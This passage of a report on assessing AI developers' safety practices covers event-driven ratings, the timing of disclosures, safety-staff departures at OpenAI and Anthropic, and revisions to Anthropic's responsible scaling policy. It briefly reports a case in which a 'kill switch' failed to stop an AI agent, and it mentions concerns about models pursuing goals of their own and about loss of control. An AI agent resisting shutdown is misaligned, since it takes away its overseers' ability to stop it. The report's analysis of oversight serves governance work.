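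They also warn auditors to avoid "over-reactivity" and acknowledge that nobody has agreed what should trigger a new certification, such as how much more capable a model has to become. This is a serious gap, because the whole mechanism depends on how a material change is defined. Several of the report's contributors work for organisations that audit, test or rate AI developers, including AVERI, METR and SaferAI, so some of them could end up carrying out the more frequent checks they call for. They may still be right that the industry needs those checks.

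### Validity conditions for outside raters

Raters without inside access can't monitor a company's internal settings, but they can attach conditions to facts that are public. A rater might publish conditions like these:

- The company's most capable public model is still the one whose test results the rater reviewed.
- The safety framework still commits the company to halt development in stated circumstances.
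- A named executive is responsible for safety and has the authority to delay a release.

If the head of safety left, the third condition would fail and the governance part of the rating would lapse until the company named a successor with the same authority. The rater wouldn't have to guess why the person left. Without such a condition, an auditor who followed the examples in the auditing proposal literally might leave a departure until the next annual review. Brundage and colleagues treat governance as something that changes slowly, and their examples of events that trigger a review are technical events and incidents.

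How long a rating stays valid depends heavily on how its conditions are worded. Suppose a rater had tied Anthropic's rating to the version of its responsible scaling policy, and needed 30 days to review each new version. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, the rating would have been valid for 20 of 134 days, because Anthropic twice issued a new version before the rater had finished reviewing the previous one. A rating tied to a specific commitment would have lapsed only when Anthropic changed that commitment.

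Validity conditions that are too narrow can miss a decline in safety work. A company could keep an executive with the right title but take away their budget, and the rating would stand. Nobody can list every way in which safety work might deteriorate, so a rater who uses validity conditions still needs to be able to issue a notice for something unexpected.

### How nuclear inspectors combine schedules and events

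The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long combined scheduled checks with responses to events. Under the system it introduced in 2000, it routinely inspects every nuclear power plant, however good the plant's record, and does extra inspections at plants whose results get worse. After an unusual event, the NRC can also send a special team. The size of its response depends partly on an estimate of how much the event raised the probability of damage to the reactor core.

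The routine inspections make the others more useful because an inspector who already knows how a plant normally runs can tell more easily whether a fault is an isolated mistake or a sign of wider neglect. The NRC also bases its response on the estimated risk, so it doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and reassessing the whole plant.

An event at one plant can also lead to checks at others. In 2001, operators found dangerous cracks in the reactor at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, and the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors about theirs. NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor's steel lid in one place. This was a worse problem than the one at Oconee, and it was nearly found too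 late.

An AI assessor could follow the NRC's example. After the Hugging Face incident, for instance, an assessor could have asked all nine companies in the Index how they isolate models during security tests, instead of looking only at OpenAI. But AI raters lack the NRC's on-site inspectors and legal powers to demand answers, and only five of the nine companies answered the latest Index survey.

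### How a fixed cut-off lets companies time bad news

If a company knows roughly when an assessor will stop collecting evidence, it can hold back bad news until afterwards. The latest Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. A company that weakened its safety framework on 2 June could have had its grade lowered in the results published on 7 July. If it had waited until 4 June, the change wouldn't have counted until the next edition, which would come out around 9 February 2027 if the gap between editions stays the same. Waiting two days would have kept the old grade in place for another seven months.

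Companies can time their disclosures around an evaluation without inside information. The Institute's survey reached them six weeks before the cut-off, so they knew an evaluation was under way. They can also choose when to publish much of what raters look at, including policy revisions, reorganisations and their own incident reports, though they have less control over resignations and leaks to journalists. Outside testing doesn't solve the problem, because according to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing and publication of assessments that use confidential information.

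There is no good evidence that AI developers have timed news around a rating. Anthropic changed its policy on 26 May, eight days before the cut-off, and again on 8 July, the day after the grades came out, but a company that revises its policy every month or so will often do so close to some evaluator's deadline. A cut-off can also leave a change out of a rating by accident, as when SaferAI's score for Anthropic did not reflect the weaker pledge on pausing development.

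Supporters of scheduled evaluations could respond by choosing the cut-off at random and announcing it only afterwards. Companies would then find it much harder to time their actions around the cut-off, although a survey with a deadline would still give them a clue, and the evidence would be no more up to date. A known deadline can also be useful, because a company may hurry to publish a better policy before it.

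When an assessor responds to events as they occur, a developer loses most of the benefit of delaying news, because news released on 4 June could lead to a notice within days. The developer still has an incentive to disclose less.

### Over-reaction

The main objection to acting on events, that early news is often misleading, applies much more to re-scoring than to notices. With a 90-day review like those at Moody's, an assessor would still have been gathering evidence when OpenAI backtracked on Illinois legislation, and could have closed the review without changing the grade.

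Notices don't spoil the record of scheduled scores either. An assessor can publish them next to the July grades and leave the grades unchanged, so that readers can still compare July with December. Anyone who has to decide this week whether to rely on a company can then read the notices, even if readers who want a fair comparison on a single date ignore them.

An assessor who acts on events as they occur will find it hard to avoid penalising the companies that journalists watch most closely. Publishing the triggers for a review in advance helps, because the assessor then has to apply the same ones to every company. So does checking all the companies whenever one has a problem. If a head of safety leaves OpenAI, an assessor can find out in an afternoon who holds the equivalent job at the other eight companies. This works for facts that companies make public, but not for incidents that they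 can keep secret. A company that reports its own failures will still receive more notices than one that hides them, unless the assessor closes a review quickly when the company's report answers the important questions.

Assessors who wait for events can also under-react, because some changes never produce a single event large enough to trigger a review. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. An assessor who checked whether each small step was a material change could have decided every time that it wasn't. Assessors have to compare a company with what it was a year or two earlier to notice such a shift, as the panel does in a full evaluation.

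## What departures and team changes show

When a safety leader leaves an AI developer, the departure alone is weak evidence that safety staff have lost an internal argument, as critics often conclude, or that the company is reorganising, as companies tend to say. Outsiders usually learn the person's name and job, and sometimes their reasons, but rarely what changed inside the company afterwards. The evidence is stronger if the company also dissolves the person's team or reduces its authority, or if the person makes a specific claim that others can check.

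### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI created its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. The team's two leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in the same week in May 2024. OpenAI then closed the team. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI, including two it had reportedly fired.

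Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was struggling to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's total. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. OpenAI said it was integrating Leike's team more deeply into its research. When more safety staff left that summer, a spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

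Leike's resignation is unusually good evidence. He ran the team, so he knew how much computing power it received, and OpenAI could have refuted him with figures if he was wrong. OpenAI also abolished the team instead of replacing its leaders. But an assessor would need to follow the remaining researchers' projects to tell how much safety work they did in their new teams.

Miles Brundage, now at AVERI, left OpenAI in October 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he had faced problems over research he wanted to publish. Some of his work went to OpenAI's new chief economist, and Brundage did not say where the other staff would go.

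### Safety moves into research

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February 2026 that researchers who built safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within the same week, warning of risks. That month, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which Gizmodo described as the apparent successor to Superalignment. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July. His resignation attracted more attention than the loss of his team, but an assessor who tracked only resignations would have dated the change to July, five months late.

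Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff within days of Achiam's resignation that he was leaving too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays a report by Wired, gives no reason from Heidecke but says he left after OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. Safety staff now report to Mia Glaese, previously head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that OpenAI was training and releasing models faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He also said the merger would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches.

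The merger could give safety researchers more influence, because those who join a project early can affect how a model is trained, while those who arrive just before the launch can only approve it or object. But an executive who runs both research and safety may settle conflicts between the two herself, and more senior people may never hear about them. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* counts Heidecke as the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave OpenAI in two years, but argues that the new reporting line matters more than the number of departures, because Glaese reports to Chen, who runs research.

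OpenAI kept much of the safety function in place. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems. Engadget's Jackson Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, noted that a head of preparedness hired earlier in the year was staying. But Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that OpenAI had now put safety under a research leader twice in less than two years. To tell whether the merger weakened safety, an assessor would need to know whether safety staff could still delay a launch, and whether they had done so since July. The Hugging Face incident doesn't answer this, because it happened in the same month as the merger, when the new structure had hardly begun to work.

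In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported more departures from OpenAI. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, had left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year. OpenAI was also replacing its head of revenue, and the chief executive of its applications business had left because of a chronic illness. Some of the safety departures may therefore have been part of a wider leadership change before OpenAI's planned stock market listing.

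### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who had not worked on safety, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself and surpasses people. According to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he spent three years at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

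Anthropic agreed with much of Coxon's description. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged the risks and admitted it had no clear plan for controlling superintelligent AI. He and Anthropic mainly disagreed about whether to keep building it.

Coxon's resignation had a large effect on public debate. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. But the resignation gave an assessor little reason to change Anthropic's rating relative to its competitors', because Coxon's main objection applied to the whole industry and he had no special knowledge of Anthropic's safeguards. In November, he accused Anthropic more specifically of planning to let models build their own successors as early as 2027. His job may have given him better information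 about that, and outsiders may eventually be able to check the accusation.

### Three dismissals and another resignation

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information. The press identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that on 9 October OpenAI called the mishandling a "breach of trust" and denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns.

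Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account. On 1 September, The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI began looking for a leak and suspected the three researchers of passing designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. The researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking confidential information.

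The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons and put nothing in writing:

- Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, says managers objected to how he communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He had been arguing for an industry agreement to keep AI systems' written reasoning visible to people.
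- Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and an OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not a problem.

All three had also publicly criticised the industry or the company. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argued that such weak and varied reasons, given in simultaneous meetings, were probably a pretext. But OpenAI's concern about its designs isn't unusual. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, but still tells its own staff not to share model designs with them. Some of the researchers had also set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear, which left investigators with less evidence that could have cleared them. Korbak says disappearing messages are standard security practice in Silicon Valley.

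Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner was a member of the Superalignment team, and Izmailov had previously worked on it. It was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

An assessor can't tell from these accounts who is right, but the dismissals could damage OpenAI's safety work even if they were justified. Staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure what is safe to tell an outside tester. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the three researchers argued in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee that the company can't ensure safety on its own.

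OpenAI's future treatment of outside testers will be better evidence than its explanation. The researchers fear that it will use the dismissals as an excuse to reduce METR's access. OpenAI says it will soon announce more collaborations with outside organisations. It has already run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, although METR says OpenAI redacted some of the findings. If METR can still investigate incidents and publish criticism a year from now, the researchers' worst fear will have proved wrong.

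David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with major launches, resigned in the same period. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI relies on trial and error, which guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures are growing as AI becomes more capable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (2026), he cited the Hugging Face incident and a more recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an AI agent. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) noted that TechCrunch had found no link between his resignation and the three dismissals.

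Robinson's job gave him a good view of OpenAI's testing. But OpenAI describes its approach as "iterative deployment", so his main argument is partly an expert's judgement of a known policy. His examples are more useful to an assessor, who can ask OpenAI why the kill switch failed and what has changed since.

### People who join or come back

Safety experts also join AI developers, so an assessor who counts only departures will get a biased picture. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's non-profit foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training AI models on people's judgements, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj, 2026) reported that Christiano would sit on the Safety and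 Security Committee and observe the commercial company's board without a vote. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*.

OpenAI's board now includes a prominent critic, Christiano, who has some power over releases. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) advises against raising OpenAI's governance grade for that reason. He writes that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He also puts the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and thinks the industry is not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. His appointment gives OpenAI's committee more expertise, and it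 will be evidence of better practice if the committee starts to delay releases or demand stronger safeguards.

Aleksander Madry's career at OpenAI shows how easily an assessor could misread a single move. He joined in 2023 and led the preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from new models. In July 2024, OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning but told CNBC he would still work on safety, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksander Madry*. He left in May 2026, saying he wanted to study how AI could transform the economy. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reported in October that he was returning to OpenAI to work on safety with Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist.

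Madry left OpenAI for reasons unrelated to safety, and an assessor who had marked the company down in May for his departure would have had to reconsider when he returned within five months. His return isn't clear evidence of improvement either. He said he came back because AI progress had entered a different phase and safety had to become a central priority, but Pachocki wants his advice on the pace of progress and what it means for OpenAI's strategy, which is a different job from running the safety teams that Heidecke left.

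### How often safety staff leave anyway

A departure's likelihood ratio depends partly on how often people leave well-run companies, which they may do for reasons unrelated to safety. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, left to co-found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a later head of preparedness, gave up the role to become an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team. OpenAI has had at least three heads of preparedness since 2023, so a change in that post is not rare.

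The number of people an assessor watches also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has five senior safety leaders. Each has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year if practices are sound and a 40% chance if they are getting worse. If the leaders decide independently, the chances are as follows.

| Departures in a year | Sound practices | Worsening practices | Likelihood ratio |
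|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 67% | 92% | 1.4 |
| At least two of five | 26% | 66% | 2.5 |
| At least three of five | 6% | 32% | 5.5 |

One departure is weak evidence, even though each leader is twice as likely to leave the company with worsening practices. Three departures are much stronger evidence, but only if nothing else explains them. If a general reshuffle raised the ordinary departure rate from 20% to 35%, three or more departures would be only 1.35 times as likely at that company as at the other. OpenAI's turnover in the summer of 2026 poses this problem, because executives with no safety role were leaving too.

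Treating departures as independent is also unrealistic. Colleagues can follow a leader to a new company or resign over the same dispute, so five departures may amount to one piece of evidence. Losing five people may still do the company great harm.

The best available count for a whole group is Kokotajlo's. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reports his estimate that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI remained in August 2024. If each person had a 20% chance of leaving, independently of the others, the probability of losing 14 or more would be about 1 in 1,100. Ordinary turnover is therefore a poor explanation, unless many left together for some other reason. Kokotajlo said they had not coordinated and were "individually giving up", but he was a critic of the company and decided whom to count.

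Assessors can avoid cherry-picking departures by using a list of names that someone else drew up earlier. In December 2023, OpenAI published the names of people who had contributed to a grant programme for Superalignment research. Transformer excluded administrators and communications staff and found that only three of the remaining ten were still at the company in May 2024. One of those three, Collin Burns, had left by August. Ten people is still a small sample.

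Short tenures are weaker evidence of high turnover than they seem, because fast hiring also produces them. Robinson called himself one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years there. But if a company doubles in size every year and nobody leaves, only about 9% of its staff will have been there that long. To estimate turnover, an assessor needs to know how many people were in a team at the start of a period and how many of them left during it. AI developers could publish both numbers without naming anyone.

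### Whom outsiders hear from

The public mostly hears from former employees who are unhappy and willing to talk to journalists. People who leave contentedly have less to say, and current staff usually don't comment. An assessor who collects resignation statements will therefore find more criticism than a random sample of staff would give.

People who leave may also have disagreed with their colleagues for a long time. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign. Transformer noted that Leike, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe appeared not to have signed it. The four may have noticed problems that others missed, but their views were not typical of the company.

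Departures also change the makeup of the remaining staff. Suppose 10 of a company's 30 safety staff are seriously worried and six of them leave. The share of worried staff falls from 33% to 17%, although nothing at the company has improved. An assessor who then interviewed those who stayed might conclude that morale had recovered.

In September 2026, people still working at Anthropic and OpenAI voiced concerns publicly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that key Anthropic staff publicly endorsed Coxon's view. Balesni, who was still at OpenAI, put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10%. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. These statements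 showed that some people who stayed were worried too, and that staff at both companies felt able to speak. OpenAI fired Balesni and Korbak within weeks, so its remaining staff may now be more cautious about speaking publicly, whatever the real reason for the dismissals.

Some former employees can't speak freely because they have signed non-disparagement agreements, in which a person promises not to criticise a company, often in exchange for money. Kokotajlo said he gave up equity in OpenAI so that he could criticise it in future, and Meta has actively enforced a non-disparagement agreement. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter complaining that whistleblowers in the industry lacked protection. If people would stay silent whether or not they had seen something wrong, their silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and an assessor should ignore it. Raters could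 ask every company whether it uses non-disparagement agreements and whether it has released former staff from them.

Coxon kept his OpenAI equity while publicly attacking the company, so by 2026 former employees did not automatically lose their shares for public criticism. Money can still keep people quiet. Anthropic was valued at $1.3 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, and anyone who had left before their shares vested, including Coxon, had given up a great deal. His sacrifice is good evidence that he believes what he says, but not that he is right. He also still held a stake in OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, when he left Anthropic, although he criticised both companies and later promised to donate the full value of his shares to AI safety organisations.

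### Questions to ask about a departure

A departure can be evidence of how a company already behaves, or it can change how the company behaves. Quiñonero Candela's move to healthcare was hardly evidence of a problem, but it would have weakened OpenAI's safety work if nobody had taken over. Coxon's resignation did not remove anyone from a safety team. An assessor can judge both the evidence and the effect by asking five questions.

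1. What could the person see? Heidecke and Robinson worked with evidence from safety tests, whereas Coxon's job told him more about how fast the models were improving. Senior people see more, but they may also share responsibility for the practices they criticise.
2. Did they make a claim that somebody else can check? Leike's complaint about computing power and Robinson's example of a failed kill switch both qualify. A statement that the culture is broken needs supporting details before it can change a rating.
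3. Who does the work now, and with what authority? A company can replace a head of safety within a day without weakening anything, or keep the same person in post with less power.
4. Could they speak freely, and what did they stand to gain or lose? Someone who has given up shares to speak is more credible than someone promoting a competing product, but either may be correct.
5. Where did they go? Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both moved to safety research at Anthropic, which suggests that their objection was to OpenAI rather than to building advanced AI. But people who join a competitor also have an interest in its reputation.

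The third question should count most when the rating measures practice, and it is the easiest to ask the company. Answers to the other questions depend mostly on what the person chooses to disclose, which can be very little, as in Heidecke's case.

### What employee reviews predict in other industries

Researchers have studied whether employees' opinions can reveal misconduct before it becomes public. In the best-known study, *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2022) analysed employees' reviews on the website Glassdoor. They reasoned that staff often know about misconduct, or the weak controls that allow it, long before regulators do. They give the example of Wells Fargo, a US bank whose employees were exposed in 2016 for opening two million fake accounts.

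*Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct* describes a study of reviews of more than 4,000 public companies from 2008 to 2016. The researchers extracted over 11,500 words from the reviews, and an algorithm learned which ones tended to come before violations. Good Jobs First, whose database of corporate penalties the study used, lists "favoritism", "hostile", "bureaucracy" and "strict" among these words. The researchers used the words to give each company a risk score. The scores distinguished high-risk companies from low-risk ones, improved predictions for data the algorithm had not seen, and gave at least a year's warning.

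Another study, *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, reports that employees' ratings of their companies fell by 0.20 standard deviations during financial misconduct, before the public knew about it. The fall was concentrated among older employees, those in their company's headquarters state, and those more likely to be managers. These employees probably had more access to private information, which supports asking what a departing employee could see.

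The ratings also helped to predict misconduct, but a drop of 0.20 standard deviations is small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a typical company from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and a rating one standard deviation below average would be only 1.2 times as likely at a company with misconduct as at one without. The ratings can help a regulator decide which of 4,000 companies to inspect first, but they can't show that a particular company committed misconduct. *Weak Corporate Culture Creates Risk of Inaccurate Financial Reporting* (2017) also used employee ratings, and linked weak cultures to unreliable accounts.

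These studies support the idea that employees know things outsiders don't. They provide much less support for treating a resignation as a warning. They measured the opinions of large numbers of mostly anonymous staff, not the departures of a few well-known people. They also tested their predictions against many confirmed violations, which AI raters don't have. And an AI developer can cause serious harm without breaking any rule, so words that predict fines for ordinary misconduct may not predict a dangerous launch.

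Executive turnover is harder to interpret than employee reviews. Boards often dismiss executives after discovering misconduct, so departures and misconduct could be correlated even if departures never gave outsiders an early warning. A useful study would have to count only departures that came before anyone at the company knew of the problem, and compare them with departures at similar companies where no problem emerged.

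AI assessors could use the method more easily than the results. An outside body could survey all the safety staff at each company every few months, asking whether they can raise concerns and whether managers act on test results. It would hear from people who stay as well as those who leave, and could compare each company's answers with its earlier ones. But safety teams are small, and in a group of 30, managers might guess who had written a critical answer. The survey body would therefore have to keep individual answers from the company and publish only totals. Staff who had just seen colleagues lose their jobs for talking to outsiders might still refuse to take part.

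## What a revised safety policy shows

A rewritten safety framework gives assessors firmer evidence than a resignation does, because they can compare the old and new texts to see what the company changed. They still disagree about what the changes mean. Critics tend to see a loosened commitment as a retreat under commercial pressure, while companies tend to say they are correcting a rule that didn't work.

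Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is a good test case because Anthropic has revised it eight times and explained most of the changes. The biggest dispute is about version 3.0, from February 2026, which dropped the language that had led many people to believe Anthropic would stop developing a model it couldn't make safe.

### Comparing two versions clause by clause

An assessor can ask five questions about each clause, first in the old version and then in the new one.

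1. What does the company have to do, and does it write "will" or "may"?
2. What triggers the duty?
3. Who decides whether the trigger has been reached, and can anyone overrule them?
4. What could an outsider check?
5. Which exceptions apply?

Changes to a policy's exceptions are easy to miss. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections meant to stop people from stealing its more dangerous models. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic widened this exception to cover all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. An assessor who checked only whether Anthropic was still committed to ASL-3 security would have missed this change.

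Anthropic justified the change by arguing that chemical and biological risks came mainly from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. But it made the standard easier to meet in the same month that it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards and had to start meeting that standard. The argument may still be right, so an assessor should record both the reason and the timing.

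Looser rules can also improve a company's compliance record without any change in its behaviour. The first version of Anthropic's policy required it to test its models every three months. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had completed the latest tests three days late. It disclosed this and extended the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed tests. The delay was minor, but a rater who counts breaches would find one under the old rule and none under the new one for the same conduct.

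### The pause commitment and its replacement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a public promise to train and deploy potentially catastrophic models only if the company's safeguards keep the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

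| Question | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What does Anthropic have to do? | Keep risks acceptable or stop training and deployment | Maintain existing safeguards and publish Risk Reports and a roadmap |
| What triggers a delay? | A model reaches a capability threshold before adequate safeguards are ready | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close competitors have strong safeguards |
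| Who decides? | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The same two people, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if competitors' risks are a major part of the argument |
| What can outsiders check? | Overviews of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, and progress on the roadmap |
| What is the main exception? | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent ones | Dependence on competitors is part of the main rule |

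The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an oversight body outside Anthropic's board. The responsible scaling officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy.

The exception for competitors is older than version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, traces it through the earlier versions. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly towards imminent global catastrophe. In version 2.0, it widened the exception to cover cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

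The pause had depended on competitors' behaviour since October 2024, 16 months before the rewrite that drew criticism. An assessor who compares each version only with the previous one, and reads only the main clauses, will date the weakening too late.

Version 3.0 still mattered because it changed the default. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The default matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the old policy kept the strong safeguards in place in that case and the new one doesn't require them. Anthropic writes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions in its new commitments apply.

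### Conditions tied to competitors

Anthropic describes three scenarios in an appendix. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
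- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, or will be able to for a model it is about to develop, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection. It will delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

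One careless competitor close behind Anthropic is enough to release it from both commitments. Anthropic would no longer have a clear lead, so the first commitment wouldn't require it to delay. Its competitors wouldn't all have strong safeguards, so the second wouldn't either. This follows from Anthropic's view that pausing alone would do more harm than good, but it means the commitments are unlikely to bind in a close race, when competitive pressure is greatest.

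METR counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy among the eight frameworks with conditions for halting development. Version 3.0 also contains such conditions, but they cover far fewer situations. A rater using a yes-or-no criterion could miss this change and give Anthropic the same mark as before.

### Risk Reports, the roadmap and external review

Anthropic added three things that it hopes will make up for the weaker commitment.

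Anthropic's Risk Reports describe the risks from its models, the safeguards against them, and why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. They cover every public model, as well as any internal models that could pose significant extra risks, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If an internal model comes into scope between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish a discussion of it. Williams and Freund write that no other frontier developer explains its decisions to go ahead in a structured way.

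The most useful provision for an assessor is Anthropic's commitment to keep its practices in line with the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report, or to report noteworthy departures from them, generally in a later Risk Report. An assessor can therefore compare two reports as well as two policies. If Anthropic reports honestly, comparing the reports will show changes in practice that comparing the policies would miss.

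The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says they are "not hard commitments", but that it will try to avoid weakening them just because it can't meet them. On 2 April, 37 days after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It also replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them. This is evidence of follow-through, but not strong evidence, because Anthropic could meet the first goal by starting work and the second by writing a report. Goals that require a measurable improvement in security will be a better test.

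External review gives outsiders the most access, but version 3.0 requires it only when a report both covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may criticise the company as long as they don't disclose confidential information. When Anthropic published version 3.0, it said that none of its current models required such a review but that it was already running pilots.

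Williams and Freund object that Anthropic is still largely "grading its own homework", since it sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but that review only checks whether it followed its main procedures. They suggest some easy additions, such as a minimum budget or number of staff for the roadmap's goals, and board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability level.

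Anthropic has since dealt with part of this objection. In version 3.2, from 29 April, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. A rater who scored version 3.0 in February and didn't look again would have missed this improvement.

### Thresholds that move

The hardest change to defend concerns AI systems that do AI research. Under the old policy, a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.

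On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Fourteen days later, it published version 3.0, which does not include the threshold. The only threshold for AI research in that version is a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

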